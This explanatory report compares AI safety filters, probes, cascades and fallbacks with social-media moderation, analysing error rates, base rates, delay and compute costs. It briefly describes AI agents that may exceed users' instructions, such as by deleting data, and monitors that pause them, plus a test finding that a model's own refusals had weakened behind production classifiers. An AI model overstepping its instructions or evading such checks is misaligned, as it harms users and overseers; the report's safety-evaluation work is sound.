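Filters and refusals are separate layers, so one can hide a failure in the other. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, describes an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With OpenAI's classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, whereas every version with full production safeguards refused them all. A tester with access only to the complete product would not have noticed that the model's own refusals had weakened. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated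 version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments at Google DeepMind that informed this deployment. They tested filters on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and left tests on the model's answers for future work.

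A prompt filter has the complete text before it must decide, so harmless openings are less of a problem, but length is a bigger one. One kind of simple linear probe that researchers have tested averages its scores over the entire prompt. Suppose a user pastes in 10,000 tokens of code, of which 20 ask for something harmful. If those 20 score 5 and the rest score −3, the average is −2.98, almost the same as for harmless code.

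Kramár and colleagues tried several ways to avoid this problem. One probe uses the highest-scoring token instead of an average. Another, their main design, computes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest of these averages. In the example above, a window that falls inside the harmful request would score 5, however much code surrounded it. Averaging within windows reduces the influence of a single stray token, while taking the highest average ensures that a short harmful passage still counts. The team wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones, because training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much.

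Their cascade has two thresholds. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions for spotting cyberattacks, and that model's classification is final. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

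This is close to the arrangement Facebook described for posts, where software removes the near-certain violations and people review the doubtful ones. In Anthropic's cascade, however, even a very suspicious exchange goes to the second classifier before the system refuses it, which gives an innocent user with an alarming prompt another chance. Google's version runs the more compute-intensive model only when its output is most likely to change the result.

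### What can follow a flag

After a filter flags a request or answer, the service can refuse the request, stop or pause the answer, switch to a weaker model, log the exchange, or review the account. Platforms can take similar actions in some of these cases, but the actions work differently when the content is a conversation in progress.

Refusing a prompt before the model answers is most like blocking a file at upload, as Facebook did with copies of the Christchurch video. At that stage, platforms can usually match a file against known material, but an input classifier has to rely on a prediction because nobody has seen the prompt before.

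Stopping a streamed answer resembles removing a post that some people may already have seen. However, a removal takes down the whole post, whereas the user may keep the part of the answer that has arrived, though no one else has seen it. This matters more for an insult, which can offend even when cut short, than for a long set of instructions, which may be useless without the second half. OpenAI's pause is more like holding a post for review before publication, except that the check is automatic and the user is waiting for the answer to continue.

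OpenAI also pauses work when an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may be exceeding its user's instructions, for example by deleting data. With GPT-6 Astra, a separate monitor checks for this while the agent works, so some harm can occur before the monitor interrupts the task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a user of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the developer interface stops. Letting the user decide makes sense because the user is the one being protected. A platform would be unlikely to let the author of a removed post overrule the removal, and AI companies don't offer that choice to someone whom a filter has flagged for possibly planning an attack.

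Fallback, in which a less capable model answers the user's request, has no close equivalent on a platform. The nearest is reducing a post's reach, which also gives the user part of what they wanted, but does so by limiting the audience and leaves the post unchanged. Anthropic's switch for cybersecurity requests is automatic, while OpenAI left the choice to the user with GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the cyber safeguards on its top model, Sol, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier safeguards. Because this would also inconvenience honest users, ChatGPT and Codex let them retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

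Falling back to a weaker model makes a false positive much less disruptive for honest users, who may not notice much difference when they want help with a routine bug. The fallback is safe only if the weaker model can't do the harm the filter was meant to prevent. That is more plausible for finding unknown flaws in well-protected software, where the newest models are far ahead, than for providing a dangerous recipe, which an older model may also be able to do. For the recipe, the service still depends on the weaker model's refusals and filters.

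A service can also log a flag and let the answer continue, much as a platform can leave a post up while it waits for review. The user notices nothing, and a mistaken flag does no immediate harm, but logging also doesn't stop a harmful answer when the flag is correct. Logging is more useful when evidence builds up slowly. For example, OpenAI runs automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that wouldn't be visible in a single message.

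Enough flags can lead to a review of the account, much as strikes do on Facebook. OpenAI first reviews such accounts with software and in some cases with people. It can then add monitoring, block more requests, ask the user to apply for trusted access, withhold advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. For accounts it considers higher risk, it can also switch the model to a more cautious setting that refuses most dual-use cybersecurity work. A platform can restrict what a user with many strikes posts, but it has no comparable way to make the user less able to write the posts.

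Account penalties are harder to target when many people share an account. A company may build an app on OpenAI's models and send all its customers' requests through one account, so banning that account over one customer would cut off the rest. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user, which allows it to act against that person alone. OpenAI also acknowledges that account penalties are imprecise for dual-use work. A security researcher who tests exploits all day may produce the same pattern of flags as an attacker, and reviewing more of the researcher's conversations won't necessarily show whether the person is an attacker. This is partly why OpenAI has trusted access programs, in which it checks who the user is before deciding how much to allow.

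## Error rates and what the published figures measure

Meta estimates that about 9% of its enforcement actions on Facebook are mistakes. The filter that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude flagged only 0.05% of queries. The gap between these figures overstates how much more accurate the AI filter is, because Meta's figure is a share of the posts it acted against, while Anthropic's is a share of everything users asked. Most of the difference disappears when both rates are calculated on the same base.

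### Two figures for Meta's mistakes

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. These worldwide estimates cover most, but not all, of Meta's enforcement.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. This is a percentage of all content, including everything that Meta left alone.

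Both figures can be true. If 9% of removals are mistakes, and those mistakes come to less than 0.1% of all content, then Meta removes less than about 1.1% of what people post. Even a rate below 0.1% can mean a great many mistakes, since 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. A quarterly average can also hide short increases in errors. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta described as a very brief period.

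### What platforms report under EU law

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is, and the largest platforms must break the figures down by official EU language. A 2024 regulation specifies accuracy, precision and recall as the measures for content that software removes automatically. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave something up.

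Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that the law doesn't specify what data a platform should use to calculate accuracy. A platform could have people recheck a random sample of its decisions. It could also count a removal as correct unless the user won an appeal, but then it could raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals.

The first reports in a common format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected them for eight large platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The first three columns below are the platforms' own figures. The last column, calculated from those three, is the share of tested items that must have broken the rules for the figures to be consistent.

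| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Facebook** | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under about 1% |
| **Instagram** | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under about 2% |
| **LinkedIn** | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| **Pinterest** | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| **Snapchat** | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | None fits |
| **TikTok** | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
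| **X** | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
| **YouTube, users' content** | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| **YouTube, ads** | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | About 59% |

When few posts break the rules, accuracy mostly measures how rare violations are, which is why Facebook's software can have near-perfect accuracy and a recall of 0.52. Suppose that 1,000 of a million posts break the rules. With a recall of 0.52, the software catches 520 of them and misses 480. With a precision of 0.96, it also removes about 22 harmless posts. That is roughly 500 mistakes in a million decisions, so accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 1.00. Software that never removed anything would make 1,000 mistakes, and its accuracy would still be 99.9%.

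The last column uses the same reasoning in reverse. Every mistake is either a missed violation or a harmless item that the software flagged, so:

share breaking the rules = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The results are rough because some platforms rounded their figures to two decimals, but the differences are too large for rounding to explain. Facebook seems to have tested its software on something like ordinary content, where violations are rare. TikTok's figures only make sense if nearly everything in its test broke the rules, which might happen if it mostly tested posts it had already flagged or removed. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items, since its precision and recall would put accuracy at 88% or more. Snapchat may have averaged the figures across countries.

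This matters most for recall. A platform that looks for missed violations only among posts somebody has already noticed will find few of them, and its recall will look high. Facebook's recall of 0.52 is among the lowest in the table, but it may come from one of the more demanding tests, so the table can't show that TikTok catches a larger share of its violations than Facebook does.

Taken literally, YouTube's recall of 0.0015 means that its software caught 15 of every 10,000 violations in users' content. That is hard to believe, because YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against such content on its own initiative in the same six months. If software took just 1 million of them, this recall would imply more than 500 million violations. Trujillo and colleagues don't explain the figure, but they say that its contrast with YouTube's near-perfect recall for ads raises questions about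 how to interpret both. Part of the answer may be that the implied share of rule-breaking items was about 1% in one test and more than half in the other.

Facebook's precision of 96% in its EU report is higher than the 91% in Meta's global report. The EU figure should cover only automatic removals, whereas the global one includes reviewers' decisions, often on harder cases. The figures also cover different regions and half-years. Meta's reports don't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

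Few platforms followed the rule on languages. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, but X covered only seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead.

Meta's prevalence figures are another way to look at misses. In the second quarter of 2026, 0.07–0.08% of content views on Facebook were of nudity or sexual activity that broke the rules, down from 0.10–0.11% two quarters earlier. Meta attributes the drop to language models it used to close gaps in enforcement. But prevalence measures what people still see, and it can be low because few people post violations. It also depends on the people who label the samples. On Instagram, the figure for nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, apparently because Meta changed how it trained reviewers and organized their work.

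### YouTube's switch to automated removal in 2020

What happens to errors when a platform takes people out of the process? In March 2020, as the pandemic kept reviewers out of its offices, YouTube began to let software remove many more videos without human review. This was close to a natural experiment, because the immediate cause was the lockdown and not a new classifier. YouTube's own counts for the quarters before and after were:

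| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **Videos removed** | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| **Removals appealed** | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| **Videos reinstated** | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| **Share of appeals that succeeded** | 25% | 49% |
| **Reinstated videos as a share of removals** | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals nearly doubled and reinstatements roughly quadrupled. Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, so the appeal rate would have given little sign of a change. But users who appealed were now right about half the time.

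These counts give only a minimum for YouTube's error rate, because most people whose videos are removed never appeal. Agarwal and colleagues argue that each successful appeal is a removal the platform admits was wrong, so there must be at least as many wrongful removals as reversals, even if the people who appeal are unusual. This holds only if the reversals come from the same set of removals being counted. YouTube counted by quarter, and some videos it reinstated in April had presumably been removed in March, so 1.4% is an approximate minimum.

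The extra errors were partly deliberate. YouTube said it had accepted lower accuracy in sensitive areas such as child safety and violent extremism, where it would otherwise have left more harmful videos up. In effect, it lowered the threshold for removal, and removals in those areas more than tripled. It expected more mistakes and mostly didn't issue strikes for videos that no person had reviewed. By September it was bringing human reviewers back. The episode is therefore better evidence of how much YouTube had relied on people to correct its classifiers than of how good the classifiers were.

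Successful appeals remain common. Agarwal and colleagues cite a European Commission review of the first two years of the Digital Services Act, during which users contested about 165 million moderation decisions and platforms reversed about 30% of them.

### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic has published three rates for its filters that are easy to line up as if they measured the same thing.

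| Figure | Share of what | What the filter looked for |
|---|---|---|
| **0.38%** (2025) | Conversations, counting only refusals that the filter added | Chemical weapons |
| **0.05%** (2026) | Queries | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| **Under 5%** (Claude Fable 5 at launch) | Sessions | Cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model |

The 0.38% figure comes from a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%. Earlier versions refused much more. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues used for their first large public test against jailbreaks refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and an improved version with similarly broad rules refused 1.74%. The researchers also found that false alarms rose more on chemistry questions than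 on traffic as a whole.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from Cunningham and colleagues' month-long trial, in which the filter ran without blocking anything. The researchers compare it with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests a drop of almost 90%. But they also rebuilt the older design with newer rules and thresholds, and that version refused 0.073% of queries. The new system refuses about a third fewer queries than that rebuilt version. Two intermediate versions refused even fewer, at 0.036% and 0.038%, but needed much more computing power.

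The change of unit also matters, because a rate per query is nearly always lower than a rate per conversation. A filter that flags 0.05% of queries at random will flag about 0.5% of ten-query conversations. Real flags probably cluster in a few conversations, so the actual figure would be lower than 0.5%.

None of these rates separates mistaken flags from correct ones. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the 0.05% flag rate is roughly an upper limit on the false positive rate, but precision, the share of flags that are correct, could be anywhere from near zero to near 100%.

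When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and that it had tuned them conservatively. The Hacker News noted that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on disruption to honest users. The 5% figure is about a hundred times the 0.05% figure, mainly because the filters covered a much wider range of content, including almost all of biology at launch. Anthropic later cut fallbacks in biology by about 85%.

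An average of 5% is also a poor guide to any particular user's experience. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests in which the rate at which Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model varied widely between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench. A biologist using Fable 5 at launch would have run into the filters constantly, while someone using it to plan holidays might never have noticed them.

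The closest match for the 0.05% on the platform side is Meta's statement that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures are upper limits on mistakes as a share of everything that passes through the system. They are about the same size, but the comparison is loose because Meta enforces dozens of rules with the help of human reviewers, while Anthropic's filter covers a few kinds of weapons. None of Anthropic's three published rates corresponds to Meta's 91% precision.

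### False alarms on public test sets

Developers of open guard models usually publish results on public test sets, where the false alarm rates can look very high. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) tested six guard models on two sets of prompts that sound harmful but are not. The two Polyglot models come from their company, Exstill, so they had an interest in the outcome.

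| Guard model | Harmless prompts flagged, PHTest | Harmless prompts flagged, OR-Bench hard-1k |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama Guard 4** | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| **Polyglot-DC2-Guard** | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| **gpt-oss-safeguard-20b** | 17.8% | 90.5% |
| **Polyglot-DC1-Guard** | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| **Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B** | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| **Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B** | 29.2% | 72.7% |

OR-Bench contains 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are not, and hard-1k is the thousand most difficult of them. The results measure how a model handles borderline wording, which might make up a tiny part of real traffic. A 90% flag rate on hard-1k therefore does not mean that a guard model would flag 90% of ordinary requests, which would make it useless. Even for borderline wording, the rates depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had the third-lowest rate on PHTest and the highest on OR-Bench.

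A model can have a low false positive rate simply because it flags little, even if it is poor at distinguishing harmful text from harmless text. Llama Guard 4 flagged the fewest harmless prompts on PHTest, but it was also clearly the worst of the six at identifying harmful English text, as measured by F1, which combines precision and recall.

Because OR-Bench is the harder test, Sharma and colleagues let the filter add refusals on up to 5% of its prompts, but on no more than 0.5% of the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

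Precision on a test set is even harder to carry over to real use. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) combined nine public sources of jailbreaks into a collection in which 55% of the prompts were malicious. In a second test, on attacks unlike those in the training data, the share was 97%. A filter that flagged every prompt in that second test would have a precision of 97%.

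### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that an AI company's users have 10 million exchanges with its model, and 100 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The filter catches 95% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, so its precision is:

95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

The filter flags about 53 honest users for every harmful exchange it catches, even though it is a very good classifier by most standards. On a test set with 55% malicious prompts, like the one Majhi and colleagues built, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 99.96%.

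The table shows what happens if harmful exchanges are more common and the filter stays the same.

| Harmful exchanges in 10 million | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% | 0.051% |
| **1,000** | 950 | 5,000 | 16% | 0.060% |
| **10,000** | 9,500 | 4,995 | 66% | 0.145% |

In the first row, a filter that missed all 100 harmful exchanges would have a flag rate of 0.050% instead of 0.051%, so a company that watched only its flag rate would have almost no way to notice. To reach 50% precision with 100 harmful exchanges, the company would have to cut false positives from about 5,000 to 95, or roughly one in 100,000 harmless exchanges.

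Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, measured the same effect on email. The phishing and spam classifier they trained reached 99.2% precision on a test set in which about half the messages were unwanted. When they changed the mix so that only 2% were unwanted, the classifier still caught 99.6% of those and flagged 0.8% of legitimate messages, but its precision fell to 71%. A slightly higher threshold raised precision to 78% with almost no loss of recall.

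This is one reason it would be unfair to hold an AI filter to Meta's 91%. Meta's rules cover things people post all the time, such as nudity and insults. Meta also seems to accept many more misses. If Facebook's EU figures describe ordinary content, its software flags at most about 0.02% of harmless items, a lower rate than the filter in the example, but catches only about half of the violations. A company worried about biological weapons would probably not accept that many misses in exchange for fewer false flags.

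### When low precision is acceptable

A precision of 2% is acceptable if a wrong flag does little harm and a miss could do a great deal. With 53 false flags for each correct one, blocking is worthwhile if stopping one harmful exchange prevents more than 53 times the harm of one wrongful block. That is easy to believe for help with a nerve agent, even if most of the people asking would never have managed to make one, but not for an insult.

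The acceptable rate of false flags depends on the action that follows. Bista and colleagues propose stricter limits for stronger actions: at most 10% of legitimate emails should reach human review or anything more severe, at most 1% should reach a specialist or be blocked, and at most 0.5% should be blocked automatically. In an AI service, many false flags are acceptable if they only trigger a second automated check or a fallback to a slightly weaker model. Bans and police reports require far fewer, since at 2% precision nearly everyone banned or reported would be innocent.

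The ordinary work of a virologist or a security researcher can set off a filter every day, so errors on the same user are not independent. If they were, a second flag would raise the chance of a real threat from about 1 in 54 to about 36 in 37, assuming that a person who means harm is equally likely to set off the filter each time. A company that treated ten flags as ten separate pieces of evidence would end up banning such virologists and security researchers.

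The same clustering makes an average misleading as a measure of harm to honest users. If 5,000 false flags are spread evenly, they affect one harmless exchange in 2,000, which most people would tolerate. If all 5,000 fall on 10,000 exchanges about virology, the filter blocks half of those exchanges.

### Precision that companies could publish, and recall that nobody knows

Developers rarely publish the precision of their filters on real traffic, although it is the easier of the two missing figures to estimate. In the example, experts could estimate it to within about 1.5 percentage points by reading a random sample of 400 of the company's 5,095 flagged exchanges. Developers may have good reasons not to publish the result, such as users' privacy, but a precision of 2% would also look bad to anyone unfamiliar with base rates.

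Recall on real traffic is much harder to measure, because the company has to find harmful exchanges among those that the filter passed. In the earlier Facebook example, a reviewer would find about one missed violation in every 2,000 posts that stayed up. In the AI example, the filter missed five exchanges out of almost 10 million, so a reviewer would have to read about 2 million to expect to find one. A language model could do the reading, but it might miss the same exchanges as the filter. Agarwal and colleagues raise this problem for platforms, where an audit will overstate the moderation system's quality if the system and the people who audit it misread a policy in the same way.

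User reports also reveal errors on platforms. Each report that leads a platform to remove a post it had left up confirms a miss, so these reports put an upper limit on recall, just as successful appeals give a minimum number of wrongful removals. If a platform correctly removes 1 million posts and users then find 140,000 more, its recall is at most 88%. AI companies mostly lack both kinds of evidence, since chats are private and users generally can't appeal individual blocks.

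Developers instead publish recall on attacks that they collected or generated themselves. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude refused more than 95% of 5,681 synthetic jailbreak attempts with their filter, compared with 14% without it. The attempts used techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data, but all of them were variations on ten questions about chemical weapons. The result shows that the filter stops many attacks of the kinds its developers thought of. It is unknown how many harmful exchanges occur in real use, or how many of them the filter misses.

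## Delay and computing cost

On a platform, delay is the time between a post's publication and the company's action against it. The post can collect views throughout, so a longer delay exposes more people to harmful posts. In an AI service, delay is the extra time a user waits, before or during an answer, while a filter checks it. Nobody reads a harmful passage if the filter blocks it in time, so a slow filter mostly inconveniences users who asked for something harmless.

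### How long violating posts stay up

TikTok removed about 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, roughly 0.5% of uploads. Software removed 178 million of them. According to B360 Nepal's *TikTok releases Q1 2026 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, 94.4% of the removals came within 24 hours of posting. The other 5.6%, about 10 million videos, would have stayed up for more than a day.

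YouTube reports views before removal instead of hours. It removed about 12.1 million videos in the third quarter of 2025, 38% of them before anyone had watched, according to TBS's *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals*. In an older chart from Google's *Transparency Report*, 55% of removed videos had no views, another 25% had one to ten, and 1.3% had more than 10,000. That 1.3% had at least 50 times as many views in total as the 80% with ten or fewer.

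Delays are much longer for content that platforms remove as illegal. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculated these delays from the 2024 records that five platforms filed in an EU database (*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*).

| Platform | Removals studied | Estimated average time online |
|---|---|---|
| **TikTok** | 90,409 | 6 days |
| **Facebook** | 8,613 | 31 days |
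| **Instagram** | 3,005 | 87 days |
| **Snapchat** | 2,142 | 136 days |
| **YouTube** | 408,400 | 286 days |

These estimates are optimistic because the fitted curve gives little weight to the longest delays. YouTube's figure mostly reflects copyright cases, which make up 92% of its removals in the table. YouTube's average delay for hate speech was 12 days.

TikTok's six days and its 94.4% describe different content, so they don't conflict, even though on the fitted curve only about 15% of items would come down within a day. Platforms attribute more than 99% of their moderation decisions to their own rules rather than the law, and the few cases they label illegal probably include many that need a legal assessment.

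Truong's team simulated posts spreading through a network of about 10,000 accounts to estimate how much delay matters. When the average delay was under nine hours, removal prevented roughly 95% or more of the exposure to illegal content. At one day, it prevented only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, it barely changed how much illegal content was in people's feeds. The exact thresholds are uncertain because the simulation assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones, but most posts get their views early.

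Much of the delay seems to come before anyone at the platform knows about the post. Truong and colleagues point out that platforms' own reports for 2024 gave median times of under 24 hours between a notice and a decision. But in INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, the monitoring group digiQ found that Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess ordinary users' notices about illegal content. TikTok took half an hour but left up nearly 80% of the content, including incitement to violence.

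Some of the timestamps are also hard to believe. Trujillo and colleagues found that X dated practically all its decisions to the day the content appeared, while reporting that it used no automation. They considered this implausible. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), a study of moderation around an election, also found a delay of exactly zero for X. By contrast, Pinterest's median time from a pin's creation to a decision was 372 days in the second half of 2025.

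### Why platforms publish first

Scale is part of the reason. If people post 200 billion items on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, Meta would have to check about 25,000 every second to review them all. At 30 seconds an item, that would take more than two million reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

Software can scan uploads quickly, and platforms already use it to block known material. But holding every post until doubtful cases were settled would delay much acceptable speech. By TikTok's figures, about 199 uploads stay up for each one the company removes. Some evidence, such as a court order or a complaint from the person a post harasses, arrives only after publication.

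Lawmakers have tried to speed up removal by setting deadlines. Germany's Network Enforcement Act gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts. France passed a similar law, but its Constitutional Council struck it down, partly because the deadline left platforms no time to wait for a judge's ruling. Truong and colleagues warn that short deadlines backed by fines encourage companies to remove too much. They propose that platforms remove only obvious cases immediately and limit the reach of the others during review. Requiring platforms to check everything before publication would be stricter than either law's deadline, because they would have to judge each post before anyone saw it.

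### Holding the answer, streaming it or checking afterwards

An AI service can check everything more easily than a platform can because the user is already waiting for the model to write. The service has three main options: hold the answer until a filter has checked all of it, check each batch of text before sending it, or send the text immediately and check it afterwards.

Suppose a model writes 300 characters a second, and a 3,000-character answer turns harmful halfway through. The table assumes the filter detects the harmful passage at the first check that includes it.

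| Method | Wait for the first text | Harmful text the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold the whole answer** | 10 seconds, plus the check | None |
| **Check each 300-character batch before sending it** | 1 second, plus the check | None |
| **Send immediately, check every 1,000 characters** | Almost none | About 500 characters, plus whatever arrives during the check |

Holding the answer until it is complete also improves the filter's decision, because the filter can assess the opening in light of the ending. In a chat, though, ten seconds of blank screen is a long wait to impose on every user to stop a few harmful requests. The delay matters less when a company runs thousands of documents through a model overnight, because nobody is waiting for the output.

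Checking an answer in batches removes most of the wait, but a filter may need several batches to recognize a harmful passage, and by then the user already has the earlier ones. Larger batches give the filter more context but make the text arrive in bigger jumps. Amazon's cloud checks streamed answers in batches by default, holding back one or more chunks until the filter has checked them, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026).

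Developers notice the delay that filtering causes. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a popular programming toolkit, describes text from Microsoft's Azure service arriving slowly and in big chunks. It suggests switching to Azure's asynchronous filter, which sends text immediately and checks it in the background. The filter's warnings can come up to about 1,000 characters late, or perhaps 170 English words, which is enough for an insult or a list of ingredients but rarely for a full laboratory procedure. An app can delete the text from the screen when the warning arrives, but the user may have read or copied it by then.

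### How long a check takes

According to *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026), a filter that checks prompts before the model starts typically has to finish in under 50 milliseconds. Guard models take far longer if they write out their reasoning first. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for several models of about 8 billion parameters, processing eight inputs at a time. The last column averages F1, a score that combines precision and recall, over three tasks: spotting harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals.

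| Guard model | Time to a verdict | Extra time for an explanation | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GuardReasoner** | 792 ms | None (written first) | 84.0 |
| **RealGuard** | 57 ms | 245 ms | 84.9 |
| **Qwen3Guard** | 64 ms | Not offered | 84.5 |
| **ThinkGuard** | 38 ms | 1,453 ms | 78.6 |

GuardReasoner writes about 269 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. RealGuard starts from the same model, but Liu's team trained it to replace the written reasoning with one or two extra passes through its internal states. A second, smaller model can write an explanation later if an auditor asks for one. In the streaming example, GuardReasoner would nearly double the one-second wait for the first batch. RealGuard would add 57 milliseconds, which few users would notice. But Qwen3Guard, which doesn't reason before its verdict, is almost as fast and scores 0.4 points lower, so the speedup mostly lets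 a reasoning model match a good ordinary classifier.

A cascade can reduce the use of specialized AI chips without saving time. Chen's first stage runs on an ordinary processor and takes about 39 milliseconds, while the larger second stage runs on an AI chip and takes only 22. In a live test with 130 prompts, the first stage settled 95% of them without the chip, but the average time was 42 milliseconds, longer than the second stage takes alone.

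### What the checks cost in computing

The average cost of a two-stage cascade is:

cost per exchange = first-stage cost + escalation share × second-stage cost

Before adding a probe, Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage system in which the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the two-stage system takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that because it checks every exchange.

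This limits how much a company can save by escalating less. Halving the escalation share to 5% would only reduce the total from 0.43 to 0.38, whereas a first stage that needed no computing would reduce it to 0.10. A probe needs almost none. Cunningham's team estimated that a probe on every layer of the open Google model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

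The researchers compared the computing costs of four systems, setting the older design with separate input and output classifiers at 100.

| System | Relative cost | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate input and output classifiers** | 100 | – |
| **Exchange classifier** | 150 | A larger model checks the answers |
| **Two-stage cascade** | 27.8 | Newer, more efficient classifiers, and a cheaper first stage |
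| **Probe and classifier** | 3.5 | An almost free first stage that escalates 5.5% of traffic |

The drop in compute from 150 to 27.8 comes only partly from the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the newer second-stage classifier alone, which would bring the figure to 50 before any cascading. The cascade then cuts it to 27.8, which is 0.56 of the full amount instead of the 0.43 the formula predicts. The production system also uses more compute than predicted, at 0.07 instead of 0.055. Both results would fit the formula if the newer classifier used about 64 on this scale, so the threefold figure may be rounded or may measure something slightly different.

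Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first Constitutional Classifiers system added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, and that the production system adds about 1% when it guards Claude Opus 4.0. The earlier numbers are not percentages of that cost, but the two scales roughly agree, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The same separate classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model.

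On a platform, the second stage is often a human reviewer, whose time costs far more than running a classifier. The share of posts escalated therefore matters much more, and a platform can save a lot by sending fewer posts to review, even if the software becomes more expensive to run.

### Where the advantage ends

AI filters respond much sooner than platform moderation to harmful content that the classifier recognizes. They can act before anyone sees the harmful part, and they add a fraction of a second of delay and, in Anthropic's case, about 1% more computing. In Truong's audit, even the fastest platform left illegal posts up for days on average.

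But for much of that platform delay, nobody has found the post. The equivalent in an AI service is a harmful answer that the filter misses. The user receives it immediately, and the company can't take it back.

Small companies also can't always keep the added cost to 1%. Many build their products on another company's model and have no access to its activations, so they can't add a probe. A separate guard model costs more. Anthropic found that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

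One alternative is a simpler classifier that counts words and runs on ordinary processors. Majhi and colleagues found that guard models running on graphics chips cost 45 to 80 times as much per request as one such classifier. When they put a cheap classifier in front of a graphics-chip model, it settled 80% of prompts similar to its training data, and the pipeline cost as little as a fifth of running the larger model on everything. This matches the expected cost when the first stage is nearly free and passes 20% of prompts to the second.

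The savings are less reliable when attacks are unfamiliar. The first-stage classifiers confidently labeled 72% of attacks from sources outside the training data as harmless, so those prompts never reached the second stage. A low escalation share reduces computing costs, but it can also mean that the first stage is missing attacks.

A service can cut off text after a late warning, but an agent can also take actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. The service therefore has to check risky actions before the agent takes them. The added delay is manageable on long tasks, which may take hours. Over 200 steps, checks of 57 milliseconds add about 11 seconds, and checks of 792 milliseconds add more than two and a half minutes.

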